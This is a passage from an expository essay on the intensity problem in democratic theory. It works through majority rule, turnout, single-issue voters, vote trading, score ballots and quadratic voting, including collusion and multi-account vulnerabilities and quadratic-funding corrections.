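The political scientist Robert Dahl named the difficulty the "intensity problem" in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He worried most about a minority that prefers its alternative much more passionately than the majority prefers the opposite. According to *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022), Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about what should happen to the western lands. Dahl also doubted that anyone could say what judgments of intensity rest on. Douglas Morgan, an early critic, found this puzzlement "peculiar".

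*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio or sit and chat. Three of them have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, has a strong one, because he is tired and couldn't keep his mind on bridge. Most friends would let Mr Smith have his way, and would think it odd to settle the matter by a show of hands. An electorate can't do the same so easily, because millions of strangers don't know how strongly each of the others feels.

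### When the larger side has the larger total

Majority rule can still serve total wellbeing, even though it ignores intensity. The argument needs four premises:

1. Everyone's gaps can be expressed in a common unit.
2. The better outcome is the one with the larger total.
3. Everyone votes, and votes for the option they prefer.
4. The average gap is the same size on both sides.

Suppose *n*(A) people prefer option A, with an average gap of *v*(A), and *n*(B) people prefer option B, with an average gap of *v*(B). Option A has the larger total exactly when

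*n*(A) × *v*(A) > *n*(B) × *v*(B).

If the two averages are equal, they cancel, leaving *n*(A) > *n*(B), so the larger side also has more at stake in total. Stakes can still vary by any amount within each side, since only the averages have to match.

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave the classic version of this argument in 1969. They showed that majority rule gives someone the best chance of getting their way if they must choose a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up or which side they will take. Majority rule is also best for that person's wellbeing if they expect to care as much, on average, about the votes they lose as about the votes they win.

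The fourth premise is the weak one. Majority rule picks the wrong side whenever the ratio of the minority's average gap to the majority's is larger than the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. On the street, the majority is 1.5 times as large, but the minority's average gap is 2.5 times as large. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) gives the example of a 51% majority that barely prefers one candidate and a 49% minority that strongly prefers the other. There, the minority has to care only about 4% more for majority rule to pick the wrong side, but if it cares just 5% more, the mistake reduces total welfare very little. Against a 90% majority, the minority must care more than nine times as much for majority rule to pick the wrong side.

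Serious errors therefore occur when a decision gives many people small gains and a few people large losses. Lalley and Weyl give the example of bans on same-sex marriage, judging that the right to marry is worth perhaps ten times as much to the people directly affected as a ban is to its supporters. The errors also add up if the same people keep losing. Dee might accept majority rule if she expected to be in the mild majority on the next issue, but if she works early shifts and lives on a noisy street, she may be in the intense minority every time.

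### Reasons to leave intensity out on purpose

Some defenders of the equal ballot would keep it even if they knew the averages differed. Having one vote each gives citizens equal standing, whatever they feel and however well they express it. Extra weight for strong feelings would help Dee, but it would also help a fanatic who can't bear the way his neighbours live. And a council that weighed feelings would have to tell some residents that their feelings counted for less.

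The equal ballot also gives voters no reason to misrepresent their preferences, because with two options, a vote for the preferred one can only help. Suppose the council instead asked each resident for a number from −10 to +10 and added up the answers. Honest answers would total −4 and keep the street closed. But Ana wants the street open, and she could write +10 instead of +2. If everyone exaggerates this way, the total is 30 − 20 = +10, and the street opens, as it would under majority rule.

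The argument about exaggeration applies only when people can make strong claims without sacrificing anything. If they must give up time, effort or some other benefit, those who care little have a reason not to make such claims. Ordinary elections involve several sacrifices of this kind, so they capture some information about intensity.

### Turnout

People who care little about an election may not bother to vote. Krishna and Morgan show that this alone can make majority rule favour the side whose supporters care more in total.

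In their model, each citizen has a gap *v* between the two candidates and a cost *c* of going to vote, such as a trip or lost wages, which is unrelated to the citizen's side or intensity. A vote is useful only if it changes the outcome, by making or breaking a tie. If the chance of that is *P*, called the pivotality of the vote, a citizen goes to the polls when

*c* < *P* × *v*.

If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, the share of people who vote is proportional to *P* × *v*, so someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote. The expected number of votes for A is proportional to *n*(A) × *v*(A) × *P*(A), and likewise for B. Apart from the pivotality factor *P*, these are the totals a council would compare if it could see everyone's gap.

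A vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be pivotal, meaning that it makes or breaks a tie. This encourages the underdog's supporters to vote, but it can't put the side with the smaller total ahead. Suppose A had the larger total but was expected to get fewer votes than B. A vote for A would then be more likely to be pivotal, and with both advantages A would have to get more votes than B, which contradicts the assumption.

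In very large electorates, the chance that one vote decides the result becomes tiny, so only people who find voting almost no burden vote. Almost any smooth distribution of burdens is roughly even over so narrow a range, so its overall shape no longer affects the result. The share of people who vote shrinks, but their number keeps growing, and the probability that the side with the greater total strength of preference wins approaches one. A 90% majority will therefore almost certainly lose if the other 10% care, on average, more than nine times as much.

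Krishna and Morgan find that no supermajority rule has this property. If A needs twice as many votes as B, the outcome is as if the gaps of B's supporters counted four times as much, not twice. The higher threshold helps B directly and also draws more of B's supporters to the polls, because each vote for B is more likely to decide the outcome.

Suppose the street were a city with 300,000 people like Ana and 200,000 like Dee. If voting were compulsory, night deliveries would win by three to two. If it were voluntary, the totals that drive turnout would be 6 for and 10 against, so the opponents should win. But if voting is twice as burdensome for people like Dee, perhaps because they work longer hours, their turnout halves for any given chance of casting the deciding vote. The totals are then 6 to 5, and the deliveries go ahead. Turnout therefore measures the strength of a preference relative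 to the burden of voting, much as willingness to pay measures it relative to the value of money.

The model also implies that only a tiny share of a large electorate will vote, but tens of millions of people vote in national elections. Many of them must vote out of duty or habit, and that kind of turnout need not rise in proportion to the intensity of their preferences. Krishna and Morgan's 2015 version also allows for more uncertainty about the size of the electorate, and shows that the side with the smaller total can win if certain conditions are not met.

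A constitution could also treat turnout as a sign of how much is at stake overall. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose that parliament and a randomly chosen panel of citizens each make a recommendation on the same yes-or-no decision. Panel members may choose not to vote, and the number who do vote determines whether parliament's or the panel's recommendation becomes policy.

In this model everyone has the same goal, but they have to find out which policy serves it. When an issue matters more, more citizens inform themselves, and informed citizens are more likely to vote. High turnout therefore suggests both that the issue is important and that the panel's recommendation is reliable. If parliament has little or no bias, the best rule is to let citizens decide when turnout reaches a single threshold and let parliament decide otherwise. If parliament is so biased that it ignores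 its own information, citizens should always decide.

With moderate bias, authority may have to switch more than once as turnout rises. Parliament then follows its bias on small issues and its information on large ones, so high turnout indicates that both recommendations have improved. Gersbach and Kolleck hold citizens' behaviour fixed when they compare these rules, so they don't show what would happen if people voted or stayed away to move the decision from one body to the other. Since citizens in the model share a goal, turnout also doesn't measure which side of a conflict cares more.

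### Single-issue voters

Most elections choose between candidates, who differ on many issues at once. Suppose two council candidates disagree about night deliveries, and the rest of their programmes differ by 3 units of wellbeing for each resident. The delivery issue decides Dee's vote because it is worth 5 units to her, but it is worth only 2 to Ana, who votes on the other issues. A candidate who promises to keep the street closed gains two votes and loses none, although three of the five residents want it open.

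Hill builds this idea into a model with three voters and two candidates who want only to win votes. Two voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the other. The gap in value between the two policies is 1 for a voter who cares mildly and more than 2 for a voter who cares intensely, so one intense voter has more at stake than two mild ones. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers, but not how much each voter cares. Before the candidates announce their policies, voters can spend money or time on the issue, for example by donating, marching or volunteering.

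The signal is believable because a mild voter would not find the action worth the trouble. Candidates respond to it because intense voters base their votes more on policy than other voters do. Where intense preferences are rare, Hill finds an equilibrium in which only an intense minority voter acts, and the burden of acting is high. Under a wider range of conditions, intense voters on both sides act, and each bears a smaller burden. In either case, the candidates sometimes propose what the minority wants, knowing that the majority opposes it. If the minority cares enough, this raises total wellbeing even though the majority loses.

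Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, looked for this kind of influence in the votes of United States senators. They chose three issues that few Americans consider the country's most important problem; in 2017 Gallup surveys, fewer than 3% named the environment, fewer than 2% gun control and fewer than 0.5% abortion. Voters who oppose gun regulation are much more likely to vote on that issue alone than voters who support it. Polls found 90% support for wider background checks after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, but the Senate rejected them in April 2013. On the environment, the committed minority favours environmental protection. On abortion, both sides have committed minorities of similar strength.

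Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so Bouton and colleagues could compare how senators at different points in their terms voted on the same bills. They also followed individual senators over time, in case the timing of the bills was not random.

Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights in the last two years of their terms, and about 10 points more likely when the comparison followed individual senators. Republican senators became more favourable to environmental regulation, but only by about 1 to 2 points. Neither party changed its votes on abortion as elections approached. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats did not shift on guns or the environment, which suggests that re-election was the motive. The shifts appeared only in states where the committed minority was medium-sized, measured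 by subscriptions to gun magazines or membership of green organisations. Senators can ignore a very small group, and they vote with a very large one throughout their terms.

Money is a less likely explanation. Bouton and colleagues note that lobbyists spend only about 2% as much on gun regulation as they do on finance or on health.

The study shows that the intensity of voters' preferences can influence politicians, but not that this influence is proportional to what is at stake. Whether someone is a single-issue voter depends on how much they care about one issue relative to others. A voter who cares a little about guns and nothing about anything else will vote on guns alone. Another voter may care far more about guns, but also care about schools, taxes and hospitals, and so give a senator less reason to respond. Single-issue voters may also be scarce. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) tested a new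 way to identify groups of people who care deeply about a particular topic, and found that these groups exist but are smaller than other scholars had assumed.

Costly action has a related weakness. In *Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (2022), a chapter of *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill argues that opponents of gun regulation used such action to show how strongly they felt after Sandy Hook. In a review of the book, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) ask how anyone can compare the burden of a donation with that of an email, and what to conclude about people who can't manage either. In the street example, a $50 donation lowers Ana's wellbeing by 1 unit and Dee's by 5. If a candidate treats equal donations as equal signs of intensity, differences in the marginal value of money distort the result, as they do with willingness to pay.

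The reviewers also doubt that candidates know voters' positions better than they know how strongly voters hold them. Hill replies that candidates would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew both exactly. He accepts that letting people signal intensity through protest would be less beneficial if protests turned violent.

### Trading votes

People who vote on several issues can also trade votes. Suppose the five residents vote on the night deliveries and on a pedestrian crossing outside Ana's house. Ana badly wants the crossing, and the others mildly oppose it.

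| Resident | Night deliveries | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | +6 |
| Ben, Cy | +2 each | −1 each |
| Dee, Eve | −5 each | −1 each |

Without a deal, the deliveries pass by three votes to two and the crossing fails by four to one, for a total change in wellbeing of −4. But Ana can offer to vote against the deliveries if Dee and Eve vote for the crossing. If they agree, the deliveries fail and the crossing passes, each by three votes to two, for a total of +2.

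Ana gives up 2 units to gain 6, and Dee and Eve each accept a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 5. Like Dee's choice between the deliveries and the bus stop, the trade shows which of two gaps is larger for the same person. Storable votes, which people can save on one issue and use on another, let a person make a similar exchange without a partner.

The trade leaves Ben and Cy worse off by 3 units each, and nobody consulted them. The traders' gains are larger than these losses, but the trade would happen even if they weren't. If the crossing made Ben and Cy worse off by 6 units each instead of 1, Ana, Dee and Eve would still gain just as much by trading, but the trade would lower the total from −4 to −8. Trading lets people show that they care more about one issue than another, but whether a trade happens depends only on the gaps of those who take part.

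Deals also require trust, because in a secret ballot Ana could promise to vote against the deliveries and then vote for them. Legislators can check on each other because their votes are public, so vote trading, or log-rolling, happens mainly in legislatures. Lalley and Weyl count it among the institutions that protect minorities, but consider these institutions costly and often insufficient.

### Ballots with grades

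A more direct remedy is the score ballot. Each voter grades every option, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Voters in field trials have often said they like being able to express finer opinions, but they might not still grade honestly if they were trying to influence the result.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, study this question for large elections. A grade can matter only when two options are close to a tie for first place. If *g*(*i*) is the grade a voter gives option *i*, *u*(*i*) is its value to the voter and *p*(*ij*) is the chance of a tie between *i* and *j*, the expected benefit of the ballot is the sum, over all pairs of options, of

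(*g*(*i*) − *g*(*j*)) × *p*(*ij*) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)).

Each grade enters this sum in proportion to its size, so every extra point for an option helps or hurts the voter by the same amount. The voter's best grade is therefore 10 if extra points help and 0 if they hurt. A middle grade is a best choice only if the voter would do equally well with 0 or 10.

Suppose the council adds a third option, deliveries until ten in the evening. For Dee, a quiet street is worth 5, evening deliveries 4 and night deliveries 0, so an honest ballot would grade them 10, 8 and 0. An extra point for evening deliveries helps her by 4 if they are tied with night deliveries, but hurts her by 1 if they are tied with the quiet street. If both ties are equally likely, each extra point helps her on average, so she should give evening deliveries a 10. If a tie with the quiet street is more than four times as likely,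 she should give them a 0. Her best grade is almost never 8, and it depends both on how far apart she values the options and on how she expects others to vote.

If everyone votes this way, a score ballot works like approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not. Nuñez and Laslier prove that the two rules have equivalent equilibria in large elections, with the same likely winners. They also prove that strategic voters with a fixed number of points to share among the candidates give them all to one, as if they had a single vote. With only two options, a score ballot gives the same result as majority rule.

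The pressure to exaggerate is weaker in small groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Overstating*, found that voters in small electorates need not push their grades to the ends of the scale. Even there, adding more grades did not greatly change which candidates could win.

The proofs assume that voters are strategic, but real voters often aren't. If some people grade honestly and others exaggerate, the totals depend on both how strongly people feel and who exaggerates. Suppose Dee gives the quiet street 5 and the night deliveries 0, while Ana gives the night deliveries 10 and the quiet street 0. Ana's ballot then has twice the effect of Dee's, although Dee cares more. Ana can exaggerate because she pays no more for a grade of 10 than for a grade of 2, whereas under quadratic voting each extra vote costs more than the one before.

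## How quadratic voting turns intensity into votes

Under quadratic voting (QV), casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*². People pay in money or in voice credits, which they can spend only on votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so the second vote adds 3 credits, the third 5 and the tenth 19. Ana can still cast many votes for night deliveries, but each extra vote costs her more than the last. Under certain assumptions, people then cast votes in proportion to the intensity of their preferences.

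### Why the square

Suppose the gap in value between the two outcomes is 2*u* for a voter, measured in whatever currency pays for the votes. (The 2 cancels later.) If each extra vote has a chance *p* of changing the outcome, *v* votes are worth 2*puv* to her on average. She chooses *v* to maximise

2*puv* − *c*(*v*),

where *c*(*v*) is the cost of the votes. She gains by buying more until a little more voting would cost as much as it is worth. When *c*(*v*) = *v*², the cost rises at the rate 2*v*, so she stops at

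2*pu* = 2*v*, or *v* = *pu*.

If *p* is the same for everyone, a person who cares two and a half times as much buys two and a half times as many votes. Counting votes against as negative, the sum of the votes is *p* times the sum of the *u*s, so the side with more at stake in total wins without anyone having to know how much anyone else cares.

Lalley and Weyl call this "price-taking" behaviour, because voters treat *p* as fixed however many votes they buy, much as shoppers do with the price of bread. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed quadratic prices in 1977, as did Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1980, for public goods that a community can supply in any amount, such as parkland. Lalley and Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions.

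### Other exponents

The square looks arbitrary until we try other powers. If *v* votes cost *v*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1, the voter stops at 2*pu* = *a* × *v*^(*a* − 1), which gives

*v* = (2*pu*/*a*)^(1/(*a* − 1)).

Votes are now proportional to *u* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1), which is 1 only when *a* = 2. Dee's gap on the street is 2.5 times Ana's, so if everyone values the currency equally, the exponent has the following effect.

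| Exponent *a* | Dee's votes for each vote of Ana's | Votes against for every 3 in favour | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 9,500 | about 19,000 | closed |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | closed |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | closed |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3.16 | closed |
| 4 | 1.36 | 2.71 | open |
| 11 | 1.10 | 2.19 | open |

As the exponent *a* approaches 1, the person who cares most outvotes everyone else combined, even if they care only slightly more than the next person. The usual fear about a market in votes is that the most intense special interest will buy every decision in this way. As *a* grows very large, everyone buys almost exactly one vote, and the result is majority rule. With an exponent of 100, buying 0.9 votes costs almost nothing, but buying 1.1 votes costs nearly 14,000 credits.

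Several exponents in the table give the right answer for the street, so that example can't show that the square is special. Lalley and Weyl call a pricing rule robustly optimal if the side with the larger total wins for any number of voters, any set of intensities and any shared value of *p*. They prove that a smooth, convex rule that charges the same for votes on either side is robustly optimal if and only if the cost is *kv*² for some positive constant *k*.

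One direction follows from the derivation above. If *v* votes cost *kv*², each person buys *pu*/*k* votes, and dividing everyone's votes by the same constant doesn't change which side wins.

For the other direction, Lalley and Weyl show how to construct, for any non-quadratic rule, an electorate in which the side with less at stake wins. If the cost is not quadratic, votes are not proportional to intensity, so some pair of voters has a ratio of votes that differs from their ratio of intensities. If the cost rises with the number of votes to the power of 1.5, someone who cares twice as much buys four times as many votes. One such person can outvote three mild opponents by 4 to 3, although the opponents have more at stake, by 3 to 2. With an exponent of 3, someone who cares twice as much buys only 1.41 times as many votes. Two such people lose to three mild opponents by 2.83 to 3, although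 they have more at stake, by 4 to 3. The full proof uses groups large enough for even a slight departure from proportionality to change the result.

### Money, credits and budgets

Because *u* is measured in the currency used to buy votes, the choice of currency determines what the votes measure. The table applies three versions of QV to the street and shows two cases of the third. The first two rows assume that each extra vote has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the outcome, and the second also assumes that a unit of wellbeing is worth 100 credits to every resident.

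| Version | Ana, Ben, Cy | Dee, Eve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 vote each | 0.5 votes each | opens, 3 to 1 |
| Credits worth the same to everyone | 2 votes each | 5 votes each | stays closed, 10 to 6 |
| 100 credits, no other issue | 10 votes each | 10 votes each | opens, 30 to 20 |
| 100 credits, second issue for Dee and Eve | 10 votes each | 7.1 votes each | opens, 30 to 14.1 |

When people buy votes with money, the number they buy is proportional to their willingness to pay (WTP). Ana would pay $100 to open the street and buys one vote for $1, while Dee would pay $50 to keep it closed and buys half a vote for 25 cents. The street opens by the same three-to-one ratio as when the council added up dollars. Quadratic pricing makes each extra vote more expensive than the last, but it doesn't remove the effect of unequal wealth, since someone whose WTP is ten times as high still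 buys ten times as many votes.

In their 2018 version, Lalley and Weyl replace money with voice credits. They assume that voters face many issues, none of them very important alone, and so value unspent credits for later use. They also assume that society has distributed the credits in a way it considers fair, so that values in credits can be added up. If a credit is worth the same amount of wellbeing to everyone, the street stays closed, which is the right result. But differences in what a credit is worth to each voter distort the vote just as differences in the marginal value of money do. If credits are worth twice as much to Dee and Eve, perhaps because several later decisions affect their homes, they cast only 2.5 votes each and lose by 6 to 5.

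The third version gives everyone the same budget of credits for a fixed set of issues. Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed it in 2017 to keep wealth out of political voting, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defined it formally. Leftover credits are worthless, so nobody has a reason to save them. If night deliveries are the only issue, a resident who barely cares and one who cares enormously will both spend all 100 credits and cast ten votes each, so the outcome is the same as under majority rule.

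With several issues, a voter has to decide how to divide the budget. If *g*(*j*) is the size of her gap on issue *j* and every issue is equally likely to be close, her best number of votes on that issue is

*v*(*j*) = 10 × *g*(*j*) / √(*g*(1)² + *g*(2)² + …).

Her votes are in proportion to her gaps, so the ballot shows how much each issue matters to her relative to the others. But the squares of her votes always add up to 100, so she would fill in the same ballot if all her gaps were a hundred times larger.

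Suppose Dee and Eve care about a plan to close the local clinic as much as they care about the deliveries, while the other three care only about the deliveries. Dee and Eve each cast about 7.1 votes (10/√2) on each issue. They lose the street vote 30 to 14.1, a wider margin than before, though they mind the lorries just as much. If instead Ana, Ben and Cy had a second issue that mattered twice as much to them as the street, they would each cast about 4.5 votes on the street and lose 20 to 13.4. A fixed budget therefore measures how much people care about an issue relative to their other concerns.

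Choosing the issues then becomes a source of power, because putting the clinic on the ballot draws Dee's credits away from the street. The economist Robin Hanson favours giving everyone equal points to spread over many elections, but he notes in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that the system could make agenda-setting more important.

Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for QV without a budget should also hold with a budget in large electorates, because each voter's spending becomes tiny as the number of voters grows. That argument seems to hold only if voters value the credits they keep. In the fixed-budget model, unspent credits have no value, so voters spend them however large the electorate is.

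Georgescu and colleagues also find that some of the strategic voting possible with a score ballot returns when there are three or more options. A voter can sometimes get a better result by giving another option more votes than her favourite. Dee, for instance, might put most of her credits on evening deliveries if she thought the quiet street had no chance of winning.

### How voters judge their chances

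These calculations all assume that every voter has the same *p*. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop that assumption. In their model, *N* people draw their values independently from the same distribution. Each person knows the distribution and their own value, pays for votes in money, and buys the best number of votes given how the others behave. As *N* grows, the expected inefficiency goes to zero, on a scale where 0% means every decision goes to the side with more at stake and 100% means none does.

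The proof is difficult because *p* is not equal for all voters. It is nearly the same for most, but it can be very different for the most extreme ones. To see why, suppose people favour a proposal on average. In a large electorate, supporters are almost certain to win, so an extra vote seems pointless and they might buy hardly any. But if their lead were only a tenth of a vote, any opponent could overturn it by buying a fifth of a vote for 4 cents. Many would, and the lead would disappear. The lead cannot be very large either, because then no opponent would try to overturn it. A close result would be practically impossible, so supporters would have no reason to buy the votes that make up the lead.

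In equilibrium, the lead is just large enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents. The chance that any one voter is such an extremist is on the order of 1/*N*², so the chance that the electorate contains one is on the order of 1/*N*. An extremist would buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. This small risk is the main reason other voters find it worthwhile to buy votes, although each buys only a tiny fraction of a vote.

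The larger side therefore loses about as often as an extremist appears, and inefficiency shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, so doubling the electorate roughly halves it. This pattern requires the outcome to switch fairly sharply around a tie. If values average zero, the contest is close even without an extremist, and everyone buys votes almost in proportion to their intensity. Lalley and Weyl prove that inefficiency disappears in this case too, but only conjecture that it does so at the rate 1/*N*.

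In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) study a related rule without assuming that values come from a common distribution. Votes still have a quadratic cost, but a lottery picks the winner, and options with more votes have better odds. They show that, with two options, the possible loss shrinks as the total at stake grows relative to the largest individual stake. Voters need to know how many votes the others have cast in total, which they could learn from a straw poll.

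Real voters may misjudge how likely an extra vote is to change the result, or disagree about it. In the version with equally valued credits, suppose Ana, Ben and Cy think this is twice as likely as Dee and Eve do. The three then cast 4 votes each instead of 2 and win by 12 to 10.

*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) examines several such departures from the basic model. Weyl relies on approximations instead of full proofs, and says he is at least 90% confident in the results he labels "claims" and about 75% confident in his "conjectures". One departure arises when nobody is sure how the public feels. People then treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so supporters of the likely loser expect a closer contest than supporters of the favourite do. Weyl notes that Republicans expected a closer American election in 2012 than Democrats did. The underdog's supporters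 therefore buy too many votes. This bias is limited, because if it made the underdog the favourite, it would start to help the other side.

Inefficiency from this effect never exceeded 5% in Weyl's examples. In one based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, inefficiency was 4% under QV and 47% under one person, one vote. But when intensities are spread symmetrically, one person, one vote has no inefficiency in his model, while inefficiency under QV can reach about 2%.

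Weyl also considers random errors in voters' beliefs about *p*. If the two sides are balanced on average and the errors have a standard deviation of half the average belief, his formula gives an inefficiency of about 5%. He assumes that errors are unrelated to which side people take or how much they care. The errors no longer average out if, for example, one side's newspapers keep telling readers that every vote counts.

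Kaplow and Kominers (2016) argue in *Who Will Vote Quadratically* that the motives that bring people to the polls in a large election may also lead them to buy very different numbers of votes than the rational model predicts. Someone who votes to express loyalty, for example, might buy votes in proportion to how loyal they feel rather than how much the decision is worth to them.

QV may also work less well when people disagree because they have different information. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* compares it with linear voting, in which each extra vote costs the same. When voters are uncertain, QV can do worse, because its rising cost discourages well-informed people from buying enough votes to convey what they know. If only Dee has read the council's noise survey, her votes should carry more weight than her own loss of sleep would justify. Weyl is more optimistic about information,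 but he compares QV with one person, one vote, which lets informed people convey even less of what they know.

### Groups that buy together

Casting ten votes takes one person 100 credits, but four people can cast 2.5 votes each for a total of 25 credits. In general, *V* votes split evenly among *M* people take *V*²/*M* credits. A group can therefore gain extra votes by coordinating under quadratic voting, which it can't do under one person, one vote. Hanson came to regard collusion as the most worrying problem with quadratic voting, ahead of agenda-setting and payments for votes.

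Weyl calculates that if the members of a group acted in their common interest, each would count the benefit of an extra vote to the whole group, so *M* people would buy *M* times as many votes as they would separately. In the street example, with equally valued credits, Ana, Ben and Cy have a combined gap of 6, so each buys 6 votes instead of 2 and the street opens by 18 to 10. If Dee and Eve also combine, they buy 10 votes each and keep it closed by 20 to 18. The margin is smaller than in the original result of 10 to 6 because the larger group's votes triple while the smaller group's only double.

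Such a group is hard to hold together. If Ana secretly goes back to 2 votes, she saves 32 credits and gives up influence worth only 16 credits to her. Weyl expects this temptation to break up many groups when the contest is close. It is less likely to break up a few extremists trying to overturn a clear result, because once one of them has bought half the votes they need, the other half is well worth the credits.

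For the California referendum, Weyl estimates that as few as three to seven of the most extreme voters on the losing side could do serious damage if nobody suspected them. If the members were tempted to cheat each other, the group would need nearly 100 people. If the public knew that collusion was likely, people would expect a closer result and buy more votes themselves. The 100 strongest opponents colluding would then raise inefficiency only from about 0.06% to 0.5%, and it would take roughly a thousand to do much harm. These larger figures are reassuring only if voters can keep track of conspiracies, and the smallest groups are the easiest to hide.

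Voters with fixed budgets can also gain influence by agreeing to support each other's causes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a single project. If Dee spends all 100 credits on the street and a friend spends 100 on a library, each cause gets 10 votes. If both split their credits equally between the two causes, each cause gets about 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.14 in total. Both voters have multiplied their influence by √2 with the same number of credits.

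Georgescu and colleagues define a stricter form of collusion, in which the group casts the same total on every issue, no member spends more credits and at least one spends fewer. For example, if one person casts 5 votes on the first issue and 1 on the second, and a partner does the reverse, each spends 26 credits. If both instead cast 3 votes on each issue, the totals stay the same but each spends 18.

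As with ordinary vote trading, secret ballots make these deals harder to enforce. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that votes must be so private that people can't prove how they voted even if they want to. An online discussion that quotes him, *quadratic voting and collusion*, objects to calling every alliance collusion. The Teamsters union, for example, deceived nobody when it worked openly with the American civil rights movement. The distinction matters morally, but open and secret alliances get the same discount on votes, and a secret ballot doesn't stop allies who trust each other.

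### One person with many accounts

A voter can gain extra votes without allies by posing as several people. With *w* credits, she can cast √*w* votes from one account. If she splits the credits evenly over *n* accounts, she can cast √(*w*/*n*) votes from each, or √(*nw*) in total. With 100 credits, she gets 10 votes using one account, 20 using four, and 100 using a hundred.

*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies square-root voting in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage money and software on a blockchain through votes by token holders. Most DAOs give one vote per token. Reformers have proposed giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens instead, so that large holders have less power. But holders can open as many accounts as they like and gain votes by splitting their tokens among them, so the proposal depends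 on fees and minimum balances to make splitting unprofitable.

Bennett and colleagues prove that such measures can't achieve this. If each account costs a fee of *f* tokens to set up and use, someone with *w* tokens gets the most votes by putting *f* tokens in each account and spending another *f* on its fee. This yields *w*/(2√*f*) votes, so doubling the tokens doubles the votes. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of 4, an honest holder with one account gets about 100 votes, while someone with 1,250 accounts gets 2,500. Raising the fee reduces the votes per token, but voting power still grows in proportion to wealth. The same holds for other rules that give large holders fewer votes per token.

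They then recalculated 50 actual votes in five large DAOs as if square-root voting had been in force. Splitting money across many accounts multiplied an attacker's voting power by between 1,172 and 4,039. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, about $75,000 split this way could have won a vote with $300 million at stake. From a single account, the same money would have bought less than half a per cent of the votes needed.

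These figures come from systems that don't check identity, whereas Lalley and Weyl's theorem assumes that each voter has one account. Weyl estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, one very determined voter would need a dozen or two false identities to do significant harm if nobody expected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people expected it. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advised against using QV in politics or corporate governance until more small-scale experiments had been done.

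### Discounting coordinated groups

Checking identities doesn't help when real people act together. Quadratic funding, a method related to QV that distributes subsidies, has had this problem in practice. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, (√*c*(1) + √*c*(2) + …)². If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. A sponsor pays the difference between the donations and this total, scaled down if the money runs short.

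Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula gives too much money to a project if donors care about each other. As with collusion, donors give more than the formula assumes, here because they count their friends' benefits as well as their own. In one example, the first project would benefit two people and the second would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who donate out of sympathy. As the number of friends grows, the second project takes the entire subsidy. Six of the eight people they interviewed who ran funding rounds at Gitcoin, a platform for open-source software and other public goods, said that the method rewarded popularity too heavily.

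Connection-oriented quadratic funding, a replacement for standard quadratic funding, sorts donors into social groups. For each pair of groups, it adds up the donations from people who belong to just one of the two, and raises the project's subsidy only if both sides have given. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated people who gave to the same project as a group. From late 2023, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 funding rounds used the new method or a blend of old and new, distributing about $4 million.

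All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better. However, one pointed out that it penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion about a good project, and four worried that smaller rewards for popularity would discourage people from taking part.

Miller and colleagues extend the correction to voting. An option's vote total under QV is the square root of what quadratic funding would pay if the credits were donations, so they take the square root of the new funding formula instead. If Ana, Ben and Cy form one group and spend 100 credits each, they get √300, or about 17.3, votes instead of 30, because the formula treats them as one person who has spent all 300 credits.

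This is the right discount for a group that acts as one. With equally valued credits and a combined gap of 6, Ana, Ben and Cy would together buy 6 votes, as many as they would have bought separately. But if they had decided independently and spent 4 credits each, the formula would reduce their 6 votes to about 3.5. The formula applies the same discount whether three neighbours agree because they coordinated or because they live on the same street, so the result depends heavily on who defines the groups. Miller and colleagues tested the funding formula in simulations and found that it did better than the original on total welfare, but they describe the voting version without testing it.

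## Quadratic voting tested in experiments and in a legislature

Most tests of quadratic voting (QV) have been surveys, because researchers can put the same questions to similar groups in different formats and compare the answers. They usually compare QV with Likert items, which offer a short ordered scale of answers, such as "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour". Respondents to a Likert survey can strongly favour every proposal. QV prevents this by giving them a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against the proposals.

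### How the answers spread out

In February 2016, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues compared quadratic voting with a seven-point Likert survey (*Quadratic voting in the wild*, 2017). They randomly assigned registered American voters to take the Likert survey, a quadratic voting survey with 100 credits, or both in sequence, and about 3,200 people finished. Everyone considered the same ten proposals, including background checks for gun buyers, a near-total ban on abortion and equal pay for women.

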